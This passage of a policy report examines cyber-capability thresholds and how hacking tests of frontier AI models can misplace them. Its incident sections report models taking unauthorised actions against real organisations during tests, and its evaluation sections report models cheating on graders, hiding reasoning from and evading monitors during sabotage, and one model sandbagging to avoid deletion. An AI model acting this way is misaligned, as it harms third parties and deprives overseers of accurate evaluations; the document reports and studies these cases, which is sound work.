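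Safeguard failures may be partly independent, because a check on an account's history doesn't depend on the wording of one request, and many jailbreaks open up only a single task. But every customer faces the same model and the same filters, and anyone can copy a prompt. Anthropic expects someone to find universal jailbreaks eventually, so assuming independence over the whole life of a model seems unwise. A developer that bases release decisions on residual risk should estimate how likely a universal jailbreak is and how quickly it could block one.

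Restricting on capability alone treats safeguards as certain to fail. This is too pessimistic for the best-protected hosted models. It becomes more reasonable as the possible damage grows, because a small error in estimating the failure rate can then lead to more harm. It is also easier to defend if damage grows faster than the number of attacks. For example, 300 attacks in one year might do more than 100 times the damage of 3 because there would be too few people to repair the systems. A low expected number of attacks is then less reassuring.

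### Downloaded and stolen weights

The two views nearly agree on open-weight models. Safeguards fail close to 100% of the time against anyone who makes the effort to remove them, so the risk left after safeguards is roughly the risk from the capability itself. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Saxe adds that attackers can train a downloaded model further for hacking, which also raises the chance that an attack succeeds.

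Deleting dangerous material from the training data, the safeguard best suited to open weights, might be an exception. AISI tested this on open-weight models that work with proteins and reported in October 2026 that it was effective and left other abilities largely intact, but that further training might undo its effect.

A developer can still defend an open release by arguing that an equally good model may already be available to download. Open models have been trailing the best closed ones by only months. Saxe wants US companies to release more open weights, partly because he thinks abandoning that market would be very risky for them. But the first developer to openly release a dangerous ability can't argue that an equivalent is already available, so for that developer a capability threshold is close to the right test even on the residual-risk view.

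Anyone who steals a closed model's weights also avoids its filters and monitors. Far fewer people would do this than download an open model, but they would probably be skilled and have a purpose in mind. Restricting the release does little to prevent theft, because the weights exist as soon as the developer has trained the model. A model that only 40 companies may use can be as easy to steal as one that anyone may use.

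If the main fear is theft of the model, the threshold has to apply during training. OpenAI's Critical threshold does, and OpenAI also encrypted saved versions of Astra and similar models. Anthropic aims to greatly strengthen its internal systems by July 2027 against threats that include attempts to compromise its weights. Until developers finish such work, part of the risk remains even if the public product has excellent filters.

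### A public version of a stronger model

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying model, so testing them with the safeguards off would give the same result. A threshold based on capability alone therefore covers both or neither, while one based on the risk left after safeguards requires judging Fable 5 separately. Anthropic judged it separately when it said that Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model, but that Fable 5 offered no unique offensive ability.

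Whether this is right depends on whether the classifiers can separate attack from defence. Anthropic sorts requests into four groups. Fable 5 should refuse requests that mostly help attackers, such as writing ransomware, and allow ordinary work, such as installing patches. Requests in the other two groups could help either attackers or defenders. Fable 5 blocks the riskier group, which includes writing exploits and finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it trusts. It allows many requests in the less risky group but blocks a large share of them as a safety margin.

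The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, argued in June that no classifier could draw this line. A model that writes secure code has to recognise insecure code, so someone can ask it to fix a program and work out the original flaw from the repair. He concluded that Anthropic could not fix the jailbreak that had alarmed the government without removing much of Fable's coding ability.

Anthropic's new classifier blocked almost every use of that method while Fable 5 kept its coding ability. Mowshowitz was therefore too pessimistic about the immediate problem, though he was right that a fix would interfere with some legitimate coding. But blocking one method doesn't show that the classifier can recognise every repair that reveals a dangerous flaw.

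An attacker gains less from jailbreaking a smaller model, or one that never learned the skill, than from jailbreaking a filtered model, because there is less ability to unlock. Calling both kinds "cut-down" hides this difference. A capability threshold should normally allow the weaker model's release and restrict the filtered one, which can pass a residual-risk test only if its filters resist attack.

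### Harm by the model itself

A model can also do harm on its own, without anyone jailbreaking it. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol took actions that AISI had not authorised while AISI was testing the model's hacking ability. The model registered accounts with outside services and made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. The setup didn't work, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had affected a real system. AISI has also disclosed a cyber test in which AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which is an attack on software or a supplier that the intended target depends on.

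The formula still applies if an attempt means an occasion when the model oversteps, and the safeguards are the training and monitoring meant to prevent or stop it. But these failures are especially unlikely to be independent, because every copy of a model has the same weights. A bad tendency in one copy is present in all of them, and the copies may be working on a great many tasks at once.

The evidence is mixed on whether the tendency is improving. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks along with a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around the test. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But AISI reported in September that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be right because the two tests offered different opportunities to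 misbehave, and good behaviour in one setting is evidently a poor guide to behaviour in another.

Monitoring is a second layer of protection, but OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told it to commit certain kinds of sabotage, it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors.

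Such lapses are more dangerous when a model is highly capable, which supports a strict threshold. But restricting the release would not have prevented the incidents at AISI, because they happened during official testing. To prevent such harm, the threshold has to trigger isolation and monitoring while the developer is still training and testing the model.

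## How dangerous cyber capability is tested

Rules based on ability alone and rules that also consider safeguards both require measuring how well a model can hack. Evaluators do this by giving the model tools such as a command line and a debugger and pointing it at a target they control, usually after switching off the model's safeguards. Every test leaves out some of what a real attacker has to do, which is to find a flaw, build an exploit, get it to the target, move through the network unnoticed, and then steal or break something.

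### Questions and puzzles

The easiest test to run is a list of several hundred written questions, which a program marks. It shows what a model knows about hacking but not whether it can hack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how the UK institute started with questions in a chat in 2023, then moved to puzzles and simulated attacks as models improved. OpenAI still gave GPT-6 Astra WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, but used it to see whether the model could hide what it knew.

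In a capture-the-flag puzzle, a format from security competitions, evaluators hide a secret string in a small system with a weakness. The model succeeds if it finds the string. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts such tasks into four tiers by the experience a person would need. The first tier requires only a technical background, the second requires one to three years in cybersecurity, the third requires three to ten years, and the expert tier requires more than ten. The tasks cover skills such as finding flaws, attacking websites, breaking encryption and working out what a program does without its source code.

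No model could solve an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time. The Decoder reported that in a later comparison by AISI, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, and two slightly older models about 50%. These percentages are consistent with 105 attempts per model, which would mean the top two were only three successes apart.

The puzzles leave out most of an attack. The model knows that there is a weakness, each puzzle tests one or two skills, and usually nobody is trying to catch the intruder. The security company Irregular does test whether models can avoid detection in its Atomic Challenges, a set of short exercises. Irregular found that Astra succeeded every time in the other two categories, network attacks and finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% of the time at avoiding detection. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had also avoided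 detection about half the time, so the models don't seem to be getting better at stealth.

### Building exploits from known flaws

ExploitBench tests the second step of an attack, which is exploiting a flaw. It uses 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. For each one, the model gets the source code, the patch that fixed the flaw and a short description of it, and has to write an exploit. The grader checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to making the program run any code the attacker chooses. A model that achieves the last gets full marks for that flaw.

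Because of partial credit, a model's score can be well above the share of exploits it completes. A model that completed exploits for 20 of the 41 flaws and showed half the signs of progress on each of the others would score about 74%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) compared Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, with leading US models. The Decoder reported that the US models completed exploits on 20 of 41 tasks, apparently those of ExploitBench, and that Kimi K3 completed none.

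Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspected that some of these old flaws were in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different V8 flaw, from the following year, that it had memorized.

This is why OpenAI also tested Astra on 20 newer V8 flaws, which became public after the model's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0%, more than three times the 11.5% scored by its predecessor, Sol, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The fall from 100% probably exaggerates how much Astra had relied on memory, because the two scores are calculated differently. The original score combines five attempts and gives partial credit, while OpenAI describes the new one as a rate of completed exploits. During this test, Astra also found and chained the two undisclosed V8 flaws, although its task was only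 to exploit the ones it had been given.

ExploitGym is a broader and stricter test, whose current version covers 869 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and ordinary programs. For each flaw, the model gets an input that triggers it and has to turn that input into an exploit that retrieves a secret from another machine. There is no partial credit, and a second AI model checks that the exploit used the intended flaw. OpenAI reported that Astra succeeded on 42.4% of the tasks and Sol on 30.3%.

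These scores are better than they look, because not all of the flaws can be exploited this way. The benchmark's creators estimated that 60–70% of those in an earlier version could be exploited this way, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the AI research group Epoch AI. If that still holds, Astra solved roughly two thirds of the solvable tasks.

Neither benchmark requires the model to find a flaw, so the results are limited evidence of whether it could carry out a zero-day attack. The tests more closely resemble an attack on someone who hasn't installed a patch, where the attacker also knows where to look. Both also simplify the target. ExploitBench uses V8 alone, not a whole browser, and ExploitGym, according to Epoch AI, turns off standard protections.

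### Simulated networks

AISI built simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, to see whether models can combine such skills. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers spread over four smaller networks. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to do this. Anterola and colleagues want to use this attack as a threshold.

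Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It could not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. But it got stuck on the ordinary computers in that range, so the failure doesn't show that it is bad at attacking industrial equipment.

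AISI then received a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that it completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. A single test before launch can therefore become outdated even if the developer never announces a new model.

The ranges have no security staff or software trying to stop the intruder, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. In July, AISI used almost the same words about Kimi K3, whose developer was about to let anyone download it. A model can apparently get through a weakly defended network without being able to complete a single browser exploit, so a threshold based on ranges would cover some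 models that one based on ExploitBench would miss.

Another test of whole attacks, Irregular's CyScenarioBench, allows a rough comparison between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. It has ten or eleven long scenarios, depending on the version, and the score is the share of attempts in which the model completes the scenario. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 29.2% and its Mythos 5 scored 36.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27%, and Astra scored 59% two months after Sol's public release.

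More realistic cyber ranges are harder to contain. During the AISI test in which GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside services, AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's scope. OpenAI said two involved Sol and the rest involved another laboratory's models.

### Unknown flaws in real software

Irregular's FrontierCyber tests models on current, off-the-shelf software and devices. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look. The model gets a goal, such as changing a text message it has no permission to change, and either reaches it or doesn't. Irregular predicts the difficulty of each challenge beforehand, according to its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

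| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the predicted difficulty was a poor guide to which challenges it would fail. There were only seven Elite challenges.

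A low success rate in this test can still be alarming. In an earlier round, Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, but one of those 19 involved a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database. The flaw let someone with a read-only account take over the database and run commands on its server. Irregular estimated that an experienced person would typically need several days to find and exploit it.

In another challenge, Sol found that a program's developers had merged a bug fix into the public source code 55 minutes before the test began, but the version it was attacking didn't have the fix yet. Sol completed a working exploit about five hours after the merge, and the developers released the fixed version four days later. Even users who installed every update promptly would have been exposed for most of that time. Irregular calls this an "ε-day" rather than a zero-day because the fix was already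 public.

Browsers are harder targets because they keep the code on a web page away from the rest of the computer. An attacker usually needs to chain several flaws together. GPT-5.6 Sol did not complete such a chain in OpenAI's tests on Firefox and Chromium.

OpenAI's experts gave Astra source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents, and asked it to break into an unnamed browser. They monitored safety and checked the results, but weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra had a working exploit chain after 29 hours. The experts then realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official release. That took another 12 hours. In a separate test on a hardened operating system, Astra took up to 12 hours to get from an ordinary user's account to full control.

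These results are hard to reconcile with Irregular's, which included no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Effort may explain some of the difference, because OpenAI let a large team of agents work on one browser for 41 hours. The two companies may also mean different things by "hardened". The Frontier Model Forum notes that several developers refer to well-protected targets in their thresholds, but that there is little agreement on what counts as good protection.

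These are the closest to a real attack of the tests in which a model works alone, but they still take place in a laboratory. The browser exploit works only if the victim opens a particular file, and the operating-system exploit works only if the attacker can already run programs on the machine. The tests don't show whether the model could meet those conditions inside a company that was watching for attacks.

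### Uplift studies with people

An uplift study measures how much more people can do with a model's help. Researchers divide volunteers at random into two groups and give both the same task, but let only one group use the model. If 5 of 50 people break into a practice network without the model and 20 of 50 do so with it, the uplift is 30 percentage points.

Many thresholds depend on how much a model would help a person. Amazon's threshold, for instance, refers to a moderately skilled person with an undergraduate-level understanding of hacking. A benchmark can't show how much such a person would gain, because the person may misunderstand the model's advice or may help the model when it gets stuck.

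Uplift studies also have limitations. Volunteers have limited time and a legal target, whereas a criminal may work for months and has to avoid the police. The result also depends on what the comparison group may use, since a new model will seem less helpful if that group already has a good older one. Even a perfect study might not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, because several companies require "significant" or "material" uplift without giving a number that would show whether 30 points qualifies.

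OpenAI has used laboratory uplift studies to judge how much its models help novices with dangerous biology. For Astra's cyber rating, it relied on benchmarks and experts watching the model work alone. This evidence suits OpenAI's Critical threshold, which describes a model acting without human help. It would be weaker evidence for Google's cyber threshold, which depends on how much more harm people could do with the model.

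### Epoch AI's review of Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it described a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws. In June 2026, Epoch AI used the public evidence to check the two claims separately.

One index combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them about building exploits and only one about defence. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

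Epoch AI found that evaluators had run some benchmarks on an early version of Mythos Preview, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one. The early version was close to GPT-5.5, which partly explains why some people had argued that Mythos Preview was no better. Several of the benchmarks were also too easy by then to tell the two models apart.

Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, offered another reason for doubt. He thought Mythos was roughly on trend given its size and the time since earlier models, although he regarded the renewed ability to build larger models as a break in itself. Whether Mythos was on trend matters for forecasting the next model, but not for a capability threshold, which depends only on how well the model can hack.

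The claim about finding flaws was harder to check because the suitable benchmarks had become too easy for the best models. Epoch AI instead looked at the flaws published by 21 large organisations. The number of serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their code, and more searching finds more flaws even if the model is no better.

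Earlier models were also good at identifying software flaws. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. This is weaker evidence if the models were shown the relevant code, because much of the difficulty is knowing where to look.

The maintainers of curl, which is very heavily checked software, had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more problems, or more advanced ones, than the earlier tools. But curl may have few flaws left for any model to find, so an improvement would be hard to see there.

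Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was more impressed and rated the model as highly as elite human researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly much better at building exploits, but that its practical advantage in finding flaws was uncertain. Its main advantages there were probably fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws were serious. This could still help defenders a lot, because people have to check each report before they act on it.

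A developer would have had good evidence that Mythos Preview was a step up from earlier models if its threshold was for exploiting vulnerabilities, but a much weaker case for treating the model differently if its threshold was for finding them.

### Time horizons

AISI also expresses hacking ability as a length of time. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its short tasks and measures how often a model succeeds on tasks of different lengths. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes, though the model itself may take more or less time than an expert on a task of that length.

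Horizons have grown roughly exponentially. In November 2025, AISI estimated that they doubled every 8 months, which would turn 16 minutes into about 45 minutes after a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, which would turn 16 minutes into more than 90 minutes. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI doesn't know whether they are exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

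The estimated doubling time of 4.7 months is fairly robust. Leaving out any one model gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's separate tests of software engineering imply 4.2 months. But AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the others.

The method has nearly stopped working for the strongest models. AISI's longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI can't tell at what task length its success rate would drop to 80%. It did so even though AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep the results comparable with those of older models. Without the limit, the strongest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

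A threshold in hours, such as requiring safeguards once a model can do a week of expert hacking by itself, might appeal to a regulator because it is easy to explain, but the time a task takes measures its difficulty rather than its danger. An expert might spend 12 hours on a harmless puzzle and one hour breaking into a badly protected hospital's network.

### From test results to a verdict on Astra

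Evaluators reach a verdict by comparing such results with a threshold, such as OpenAI's Critical threshold. OpenAI's published evidence on Astra mainly concerns the part of that threshold about exploiting zero-days in many hardened, critical systems.

GPT-5.6 Sol found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities in Irregular's tests, but it did not build a full exploit chain against either browser tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated it High, one level below Critical. The lack of a full chain mattered more to this rating than any benchmark score. ExploitBench could not have determined whether the model was Critical, because it gives the model vulnerabilities that are already known.

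In early August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Sol had not produced working exploit chains against a hardened browser and operating system, but by 1 September OpenAI could point to such chains for Astra.

This evidence fits most of the threshold's wording, but one browser and one operating system may not count as "many" systems. OpenAI also ran an internal test, Sandbox Bench, with 22 targets of the kinds it uses to run code, read files and control network traffic. Astra broke into 10 of them and Sol into one, and all but one of the flaws in the test were zero-days. Irregular's results add phones and databases. But not all of these targets were hardened or critical, and the threshold includes no minimum number.

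OpenAI set no reference scores for Astra's cyber tests, as it did in biology. In a test on troubleshooting virology experiments, the reference score was 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile would get. Astra scored 56%. OpenAI calls such scores indicative and still makes an overall judgement, but they let outsiders see whether a model has reached the level OpenAI set.

The verdict was still reasonable, because a model that has broken into a browser and an operating system in about two days of work can probably break into others. But another company with the same results could have required break-ins to more than two hardened systems, and so rated Astra High while reporting every test accurately.

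## Why a test result can misplace a model

A developer can set a clear threshold and apply it honestly, yet still put a model on the wrong side of it because the test result was wrong. Some errors make a model look weaker than it is, and others make it look stronger. These errors come from different parts of the test, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### How hard the testers try

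Elicitation is the work testers do to bring out a model's full ability, through tools, prompts, extra training and computing time. Too little of it lowers the model's score. A model that can only write text must predict how a program will react to an attack, whereas one with a command line can run the program and check. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers have no standard method of elicitation, so their results are hard to compare. If one company's model scores ten points higher than another's, part of the gap may come from differences in the tools.

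Computing time matters at least as much. At AISI, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied what happens when models get far more tokens than usual and can try again after a wrong answer. On 71 capture-the-flag puzzles, the limit was 50 million tokens per attempt, and all ten models were still improving when they reached it. The researchers measured this with a simple slope:

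**growth at the limit = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀ 2**

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and the researchers treated anything below one point as weak growth. For example, if a hypothetical model scored 60% with 25 million tokens and 61% with 50 million, its score would be growing by about 3.3 points per tenfold increase. The 61% would then be a lower bound on what the model can do, and someone with a larger token budget would get more out of it.

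The size of the error varies a lot between tests. Going from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added an average of 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, going from about 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points. Testers therefore can't apply one standard correction to every score.

Newer models also gain more from large budgets, because they can solve harder tasks given enough time. A test with a small fixed budget therefore understates the capabilities of new models more than those of old ones, and a developer that uses it to track progress towards a threshold will think the threshold is further off than it is.

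Extra spending doesn't always improve a model's score. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that scores on Cybench, another set of hacking puzzles, rose unevenly with money and tokens. On BOTS v1, a test of investigating attacks, the most expensive runs did not necessarily do best. The extra money often paid for more searches after the model had missed the key evidence. If that pattern holds elsewhere, testing on a tight budget understates a model's ability to attack more than its ability to defend.

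### What 20 failures prove

Suppose a model fails all 20 hard tasks in a test. It is tempting to conclude that it can't do them. But if its true success rate is p, and the tasks are equally hard and independent, the chance that it fails all 20 is (1 − p)²⁰. This falls to 5% only when p is about 14%:

**1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139**

If a model fails all 20 attempts at a task, testers can be 95% confident only that its true success rate is below about 14%. To bring that bound below 1%, they would need 299 straight failures. The same calculation applies to Irregular's FrontierCyber test, where GPT-6 Astra scored 0% on the seven Elite challenges. If Astra had one try at each, its true success rate on challenges of that kind could be as high as 35%.

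Attackers can also try more often than testers do. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts will fail all 20 tasks about two times in three, and the testers will record a zero. But someone who makes 100 independent attempts with the same model will succeed at least once about 87% of the time:

**1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.867**

Real attempts are rarely independent. A model might average 2% because it always solves one task in 50 and never solves the others, in which case trying again doesn't help an attacker. Testers can distinguish this from a 2% chance on every task by repeating each task many times. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts. This sensibly excludes flukes, but a model with a 2% chance on a task would meet that standard only about 0.4% of the time.

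How many attempts an attacker gets depends on the target. Repeated failures against a bank's live network may alert the bank, but anyone can download a browser and attack their own copy for a month without being noticed. A low success rate is therefore less reassuring for a threshold about finding zero-days in widely available software than for one about breaking into networks.

### Leaked answers and tests that are too easy

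Contamination, where a model's training data includes the test answers or something close to them, raises the model's score. The Frontier Model Forum warns that some success on capture-the-flag puzzles may come from published solutions in the training data. Similarly, Astra recalled a browser flaw from a later year than the flaw it was supposed to exploit.

A model can also find answers during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how the model, during a test of finding obscure facts online, recognised the benchmark and decrypted the answers. Cutting off the internet prevents this, but it also removes a tool that any real attacker would have, so the score may be too low. Keeping the tasks secret, as the US government does with its cyber benchmark, avoids that problem, but outsiders then can't check the test.

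A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. A model with a perfect score may be slightly or vastly more capable than the test requires. Saturation can happen quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reported that OpenAI's models went from 27% to 76% on capture-the-flag challenges between August and November 2025.

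METR (2026) had a similar problem with Claude Mythos 5 in June. It gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find out quickly what it could not do. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not put an upper limit on its ability. METR still judged the model to be roughly on trend, based partly on what it knew of earlier models and a little information from Anthropic. That judgment may well be right, but it is closer to a forecast than a measurement, and forecasts from past trends are least reliable when capability jumps suddenly.

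### Cheating, and three estimates for one model

Models sometimes get a result by breaking the test's rules, which makes the score too high if testers don't notice. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model the institute checked tried this in some of the hacking tests. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target or probed the test software for the answer. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more.

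If testers do notice a model cheating, they still have to decide how to count it. METR faced this decision in June 2026 when it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. METR bases this measure on a 50% success rate, while AISI uses 80%. The test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

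METR caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its draft submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer. METR (2026) published three estimates:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
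| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

A rule might require stronger safeguards once a model's time horizon reaches 60 hours. Under METR's usual scoring, Sol is well short of that threshold, and even the top of its confidence interval is below 60 hours. If METR discards the cheating attempts or counts them as successes, Sol crosses the threshold. The model and its answers are the same in each case, so the scoring choice alone determines whether the developer has to act.

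METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research. It also concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Using other evidence was sensible, but a rule based only on the time horizon would not have allowed it.

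How to count cheating depends on what the threshold is for. A test of whether a model can write working software should count a stolen answer as a failure. But a model that exploits a bug in the test environment has shown some of the ability that a hacking threshold is meant to detect. METR's tasks were about software, so the 270-hour figure doesn't measure Sol's hacking ability. The issue does arise in hacking tests such as ExploitGym, which rejects an exploit if it uses a flaw other than the intended one. This keeps scores comparable but can understate a model's hacking ability. Testers could report success within the rules and success by any means separately.

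### Networks that nobody defends

Most simulated networks have no security staff, so a model's success there overstates how well it would do against a company that monitors its network. The error could be large for a long attack. Nobody has published a good figure for the chance of detection, but suppose for illustration that each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, had an independent 5% chance of alerting someone who then stopped the attack. A model that could otherwise complete every step would finish only about 19% of the time. One that completes the network in six of ten attempts without defenders, as a later version of Mythos Preview did, would finish about 12% of the time.

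For some targets, though, the error is small. Many small organisations have nobody watching their networks at night, and an attacker can choose to target them. An undefended network is a poor test for thresholds such as OpenAI's, which refer to hardened targets, but a reasonable test of whether a model endangers the least protected organisations. Adding defenders would create another difficulty, because the result would then depend on their skill as well as on the model.

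Tests can also harm people who are not part of them. In summer 2026, hacking tests with safeguards switched off led to real intrusions. In one, according to CyberInsider, an AI agent using OpenAI's models accessed and modified a repository at Hugging Face. Anthropic said in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 AISI test runs.

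AISI had deliberately allowed internet access in those tests, which was its standard practice at the time, but it has since stopped. AISI (2026) argues that a test environment has to prevent harm even if the model misbehaves. That seems clearly right, but sealing the environment makes the results less accurate, because the model can't look up a manual or download a tool. Its scores are also no longer directly comparable with those of models that could.

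### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that worked out all the right answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. Recognising a test can also raise a model's score, as when Opus 4.6 identified the benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

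In 96% of runs, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests how a model behaves rather than what it can do. The figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

The 96% figure doesn't show that the model behaved differently in those runs. It may have considered the possibility and dismissed it, or believed it and carried on as before. The figure is even weaker evidence about capability tests. A model that has to find a secret string in a toy server will almost certainly realize it is in a test, but it can still try its best. Its score will be too low only if it also has a reason to hide its ability and succeeds in doing so. Still, given the figure, testers can no longer assume that the model hasn't thought about being tested.

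There is less evidence on how evaluation awareness affects behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic linked awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of its automated audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave little or no indication of which way these choices went or how much they mattered.

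In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The study took a few days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models' safety behaviour in tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they behaved well only when watched. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured substantially improved its behaviour if the description was correct and substantially worsened it if not.

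The two results are compatible, because peralice's extra line also told the model what the benchmark measured. They suggest that a model's guess about the purpose of a test matters more than whether it knows it is being tested. Both studies are about safety behaviour, so applying them to hacking scores is speculative. If they do apply, the danger is that a model guesses that a high score will lead to its restriction and has some reason to avoid that.

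Awareness of being tested might also make a model more willing to attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the real people it was targeting were part of a simulation. Such a model may show more hacking ability in a test than it would use if it believed its victims were real. This error is smaller for misuse thresholds, because a criminal can tell the model that everything is simulated.

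### False alarms and misses

Since no test is free of these errors, a developer has to decide which kind it would rather make. In a false alarm, the developer restricts a model below the threshold, loses time and sales, and keeps a useful tool from defenders. In a miss, it releases a model above the threshold and risks whatever harm follows.

Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, M the harm a dangerous model would do if released, s the share of that harm a restriction would prevent, and R the cost of the restriction. Restricting is worthwhile if

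**p × s × M > R**

In an invented example, a dangerous model would cause $5 billion in harm if released, and restricting it would cost $200 million. If the restriction would prevent all the harm, it is worth imposing once the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 4%. If it would prevent only half the harm, perhaps because attackers have another model to turn to, that probability must exceed 8%. In either case, a developer that waits until its model is more likely than not to be dangerous will wait far too long.

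OpenAI acted on a standard of this kind when it slowed work on Astra in August 2026, before it knew the model was Critical. OpenAI said its stricter security standards, which also followed from the Hugging Face incident, had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

A company acting only in its own interest would restrict a model later than society would want, because it bears much of the loss from a false alarm while most of the harm from a miss falls on hospitals, businesses and other victims. In the example, a developer that expected to bear only a tenth of the harm would not restrict the model until the probability reached 40%.

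The developer can also correct one mistake more easily than the other. It can lift an unnecessary restriction after a few more weeks of testing, but it can't take back exploits or downloaded weights. This is a reason to take short precautions on weak evidence and then run better tests, rather than rely on a single decision that has to be right the first time.

### Why a fixed score ages

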